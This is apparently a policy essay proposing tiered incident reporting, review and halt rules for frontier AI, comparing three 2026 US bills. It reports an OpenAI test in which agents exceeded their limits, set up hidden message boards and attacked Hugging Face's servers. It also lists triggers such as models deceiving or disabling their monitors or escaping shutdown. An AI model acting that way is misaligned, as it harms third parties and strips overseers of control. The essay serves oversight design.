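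Let *p* be the chance that a case is dangerous, *L* the loss from missing it and *C* the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose a review costs $2 million and a missed danger costs $100 million. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. Reviewing 100 cases that each have a 2% chance of being dangerous would cost $200 million and prevent, on average, two losses totaling $200 million, so the reviews would break even.

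The rule assumes that a review always prevents the loss. If reviewers caught only half of the dangerous cases, the threshold would double to 4%.

Nobody can estimate *p* to the nearest percentage point for a new kind of incident, so the rule is more useful for drafting the list, where it shows how strong a warning each item should be. With these numbers, a fact that signals real danger one time in 50 belongs on the list for review. A drafter who included only facts that signal danger more often than not would set the threshold 25 times too high.

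A halt needs a higher threshold than a review because it imposes a greater burden. If that burden is ten times as great, the threshold rises to 20%, and officials should investigate while work continues when *p* is between 2% and 20%. A halt also gives an official great power over a company, and it can stop safety research and take a tool away from people who use it to fix security flaws. A review will usually raise or lower *p*, so it makes sense to review first unless the danger is too urgent.

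The formula is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* were 100,000 times *C*, the formula would justify the same halt at a probability of one in 10,000, and somebody could probably produce an estimate that high for any frontier model. The scheme therefore requires officials to prove a listed fact, such as a failed shutdown, rather than the probability of a disaster. In the table below, "more likely than not" refers to that fact.

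### The three tiers

| | Notification | Escalated review | Restriction or halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the finding | Developer | Government reviewers | Head of the agency |
| Standard of proof | Specific evidence that an item may apply | Credible evidence that it applies, even if doubts remain | More likely than not |
| Written record | What happened, which item may apply, what nobody yet knows | The item, the evidence, and reasons for reviewing or declining | The item, the evidence, narrower measures considered, conditions for lifting the order |
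| Selection stage | Agency closes the file, asks questions or warns others | Reviewers decide whether to investigate and how deeply | Agency head chooses no order, a restriction or a halt |

A developer would have three days to notify the agency after its staff first had evidence of any of these:

1. one or more copies of a model got past limits their developer had set, or used a system or account without permission;
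2. someone accessed or copied a frontier model's weights without permission;
3. a model misled or disabled a person or program that its developer relied on to control or monitor it;
4. a model reached a warning score on a test of dangerous capabilities;
5. a model contributed to a death or serious injury, or a harm that the developer must track rose above an agreed limit.

The first and third items exclude behaviour that testers meant to produce, as long as it stays inside the test. Only the fifth requires that someone was harmed.

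A case becomes eligible for review if:

1. an event under the first item reached an outsider's system, or happened again after staff had noticed it;
2. a copy of the weights left the developer's control;
3. the deception defeated a control that could have stopped the model;
4. the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a published capability threshold;
5. a tracked harm stayed above its limit for two reporting periods in a row.

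The list for a restriction or halt is closed, with no catch-all:

1. the developer tried and failed to shut down every running copy of a model, or cannot account for them all;
2. a model at the highest capability level is running without safeguards that meet a standard published beforehand;
3. an unauthorised attack happened again after the developer reported that it had fixed the cause;
4. a harm that a completed review traced to the model is still above its limit after the deadline for a fix.

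At the first tier, the developer must still send its report but can attach mitigating evidence. At the second, it might show that the model reached only dummy data, or that the released version behaves differently. While a review is open, one of the developer's senior managers must sign any decision to continue the activity. At the third tier, the government has to justify its order, and the developer can argue that a narrower one would be enough.

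Whatever the findings, the agency may decline to impose a halt, just as a Georgia jury may decline to impose death. Jurors can spare a defendant without giving a reason, but reviewers who decline to impose a halt in an eligible case would have to explain why in writing, because in this setting wrongly declining is usually more harmful than wrongly halting.

The agency could also open a case that the developer never reported, after hearing from an employee, a victim or another company. This would let the agency correct a developer's decision not to report, though it would need the same listed finding to open the case.

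### A catch-all made of facts

An event that fits none of the items would still require notification if any two of the following were true, and would be eligible for review if any three were:

- staff could not explain the model's behaviour within three days;
- the developer stopped a run, cancelled a credential or changed a safeguard because of it;
- it affected a person or system outside the company;
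- the same behaviour appeared in another model or on another occasion.

An auditor can check a company's records for each of these and determine that it is absent. Physical abuse had the same advantage over "vile" in Georgia's catch-all factor. If reviewers find that a catch-all case was serious, the agency can add that kind of event to the first two lists for 18 months while it consults on a permanent item.

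Every permanent item would expire after three years unless the agency renewed it with written reasons. Nobody would then have to propose removing an item, a step that was politically awkward with aggravating factors. But the agency shouldn't let an item expire merely because nobody has used it, since it might cover a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Test results could be reason enough to renew it.

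Each year the agency would publish how many notices it received, what share qualified for review, and how many led to a review or an order. It would report these figures for each item and for the whole list, because narrow items can add up to a broad list. If more than half of the notices qualified, the agency would have to tighten the list or defend it.

Those figures leave out events that companies never reported. Auditors would therefore check a random sample of each company's internal security alerts. Suppose a company had 20,000 alerts in a year, and auditors sampled 200 and found two that it should have reported. The best estimate would be 200 missed reports, though the true number could plausibly be from about 24 to 700. A larger sample would narrow that range.

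Reviewers would also have to name the most similar earlier cases and explain any difference in treatment. Unlike Georgia's proportionality review, these comparisons could also show that a case deserved more scrutiny than it got. They would help little in the first year or two, when there would be few cases to compare.

### The Hugging Face attack under the scheme

Around 26 May, OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board and internet access. Both were outside the test's limits, so the company would have had to send a notice by about 29 May. The agency might reasonably have asked a few questions and closed the file, since the agents had done little damage.

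Staff found the second board on 27 June. As a repeat, it would have made the case eligible for review, and another notice would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A government team could hardly have finished a review before the attack. But a senior manager would have had to sign the decision to let the test continue, which was actually based on advice from the staff on call. Requiring that signature might have prevented the attack, although a manager in a hurry could have signed without reading much.

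The attack clearly justified a review because the agents had entered a third party's servers. OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July, three days after it linked its agents to the break-in. By then it had already told the public, so the review would have mattered more than the report. Reviewers could have examined OpenAI's safeguards and investigation, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. OpenAI could have presented its finding that agents running in ChatGPT's public setup were far less likely to attack infrastructure. That finding would have been a good reason to concentrate on testing and leave the public product alone.

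The scheme works less well at the top tier. OpenAI could apparently shut the agents down, had not rated the model at its highest capability level, and had never told the agency that it had fixed the problem. None of the four findings for a halt clearly applied, so OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop the largest training run. A drafter who found that unacceptable could add uninstructed attacks on outsiders to the closed list, but limit any order to the activity in which the attack happened. That addition seems sensible, and it also shows how quickly one notorious case can lengthen a list.

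### Harm to chatbot users under the scheme

The chatbot case falls under the fifth item, a tracked harm that rises above a limit. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, so the company would have been over a limit of 0.05% from the start. There is no agreed basis for choosing such a limit, whether for the rate or for the total number of people.

Once the agency had chosen its limits, reviewers deciding eligibility would only have to find that the company had exceeded one, without first proving that chatbots had caused the symptoms. The question of cause belongs in the review, where OpenAI could offer evidence about people who do not use chatbots. If 0.05% of similar people would have had the same symptoms anyway, chatbots might account for the other 0.02%, which is about 160,000 people.

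The review rule fits this case badly. Some harm is almost certain, so *p* is close to 1 and applying the formula would mean a review every week indefinitely. The decision should depend on how much harm the next review would prevent, which could be a great deal for the first and very little for the fifth. Each review therefore ends with a target and a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the fourth item on the closed list allows a restriction, perhaps on a feature the review linked to the harm. Switching off a service with around 800 million weekly users would be much harder to defend, partly because some of them rely on it for support.

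This could take a year or more, and people would be getting hurt in the meantime. Several companies could also each stay under their limits while together causing a large harm, unless the agency added up their figures. So the scheme works better for a sudden failure at one company than for a slow harm across an industry.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as creating a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in what triggers these measures.

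| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| What leads to an outside assessment | The developer's size (July version) | A planned release | Planned use inside or outside the company |
| Who assesses | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What can stop a model | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Lack of approval | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency order |

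The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Lori Trahan has since revised it. In this reference's view, the July version comes closest to guided discretion. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order can rest on a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

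These are good safeguards, and the scheme above could adopt them unchanged for its third tier. The finding is less well drafted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk, much as SB 53 does, as a *risk* of disaster. Read literally, a risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so the word "imminent" may exclude very little. A court might well read it more strictly, but a drafter should make the stricter meaning explicit because the finding can lead to a halt.

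The July bill's list of incidents is better than California's. It has the same four items, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt, so developers would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The chatbot harm would not qualify as a catastrophe, because the deaths or damage must come from "a single incident". FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a June draft had no such limit, but that draft left out deception, which the July bill includes.

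The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Officials can therefore avoid covering too many developers as training gets cheaper and more of them cross the thresholds. But if better methods produce dangerous models with less computing power, officials cannot lower the computing threshold to include them, even though the bill directs officials to cover the models that present catastrophic risk.

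The MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. SAFE AI, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before companies used them internally or released them. Every covered model gets an assessment under either bill, so the review stage does little narrowing. This matters less than it did in Arizona, because there are only a few frontier developers and an assessment is not a punishment. But a check before release doesn't address an accident during development. SAFE AI comes closer, because it covers internal use and, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), incident reporting, though lawyers could argue about whether a test like OpenAI's counts as internal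 use.

In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies. SAFE AI would provide them, but FRONTIER would not. SAFE AI would also let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A real gap in the scheme above is that it has no trigger for the pace of development.

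SAFE AI's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, officials would have the most drastic power without most of the reports and tests that could help them decide when to use it. Starting with notification would be better, because it is cheap and needs little preparation.

### Companies that design around the list

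Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just outside it. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* points out that the June draft's revenue threshold would let a well-funded developer with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, avoid the stricter rules. The July text still has this problem. A "large" developer must have both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a developer that spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would not count. It would have to report incidents, but would not need a published safety framework or a yearly audit. Requiring only one of the two conditions would mostly fix this, although it would also cover some companies that have high revenue but spend little on AI.

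The scheme's incident items are harder to avoid because they describe what a model did, regardless of the company's size or the technique involved. But a company that doesn't look for incidents or keeps poor records may never have evidence that an item applies. Random audits help only if there are records to sample, so the agency should set a minimum standard for logs and treat missing logs as a violation. It should also approve the capability tests and warning scores in advance, or a developer could choose a combination that its models will never trigger. A determined company could probably still hide something, as it could under any of the three bills.

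### Reviewers with too many cases

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a review requirement is effective only if the responsible agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private assessment industry.

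With so few labs, the workload looks manageable. Suppose each lab sent 80 notices a year, about the number of times OpenAI lost control of its agents, according to California's complaint. The agency would then receive 400 notices a year. If a tenth of them led to a review, and each review occupied three people for four weeks, the agency would need about 11 full-time reviewers. If half led to a review, it would need about 55. The yearly count would show which case applied.

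A backlog also raises the 2% threshold for review. When every reviewer is busy, taking one case delays another, and *C* rises to include the danger of that delay. Reviewers should then start with the cases where *p* × *L* is highest and combine notices that share a cause. They should not reduce the backlog by telling companies to report less, because they need that information to choose which cases to take.

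Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Freedman argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Private verifiers could add capacity quickly, but those that depend on developers for business may hesitate to report bad results. The July bill tries to limit this problem with licences and conflict-of-interest rules. In this scheme, private verifiers could do the testing and government reviewers could make the findings.

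### Officials with a catch-all

Officials could use the catch-all to investigate whatever they disliked, and a review can be intrusive for a company even if it ends without an order. But they would have to point to three of the four facts and give their reasons in writing, and they could never use the catch-all to stop a model. The yearly count would also show if they relied on it too often.

The closed list at the top has the opposite weakness. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress also used a short list. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. On that description, a model that helped someone build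 a chemical weapon would not qualify unless one of the listed causes was also present. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) called the bill much weaker than FRONTIER.

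The scheme's closed list avoids part of this problem because it names failures of control rather than types of weapon. A model with the highest level of chemical capability and inadequate safeguards would meet the second item. But that item works only if someone has already defined a highest level for the capability. If nobody has defined the danger, the agency could investigate and warn other developers but could not order a halt. It would have to ask the company to stop or go to court under a general law, as California did.
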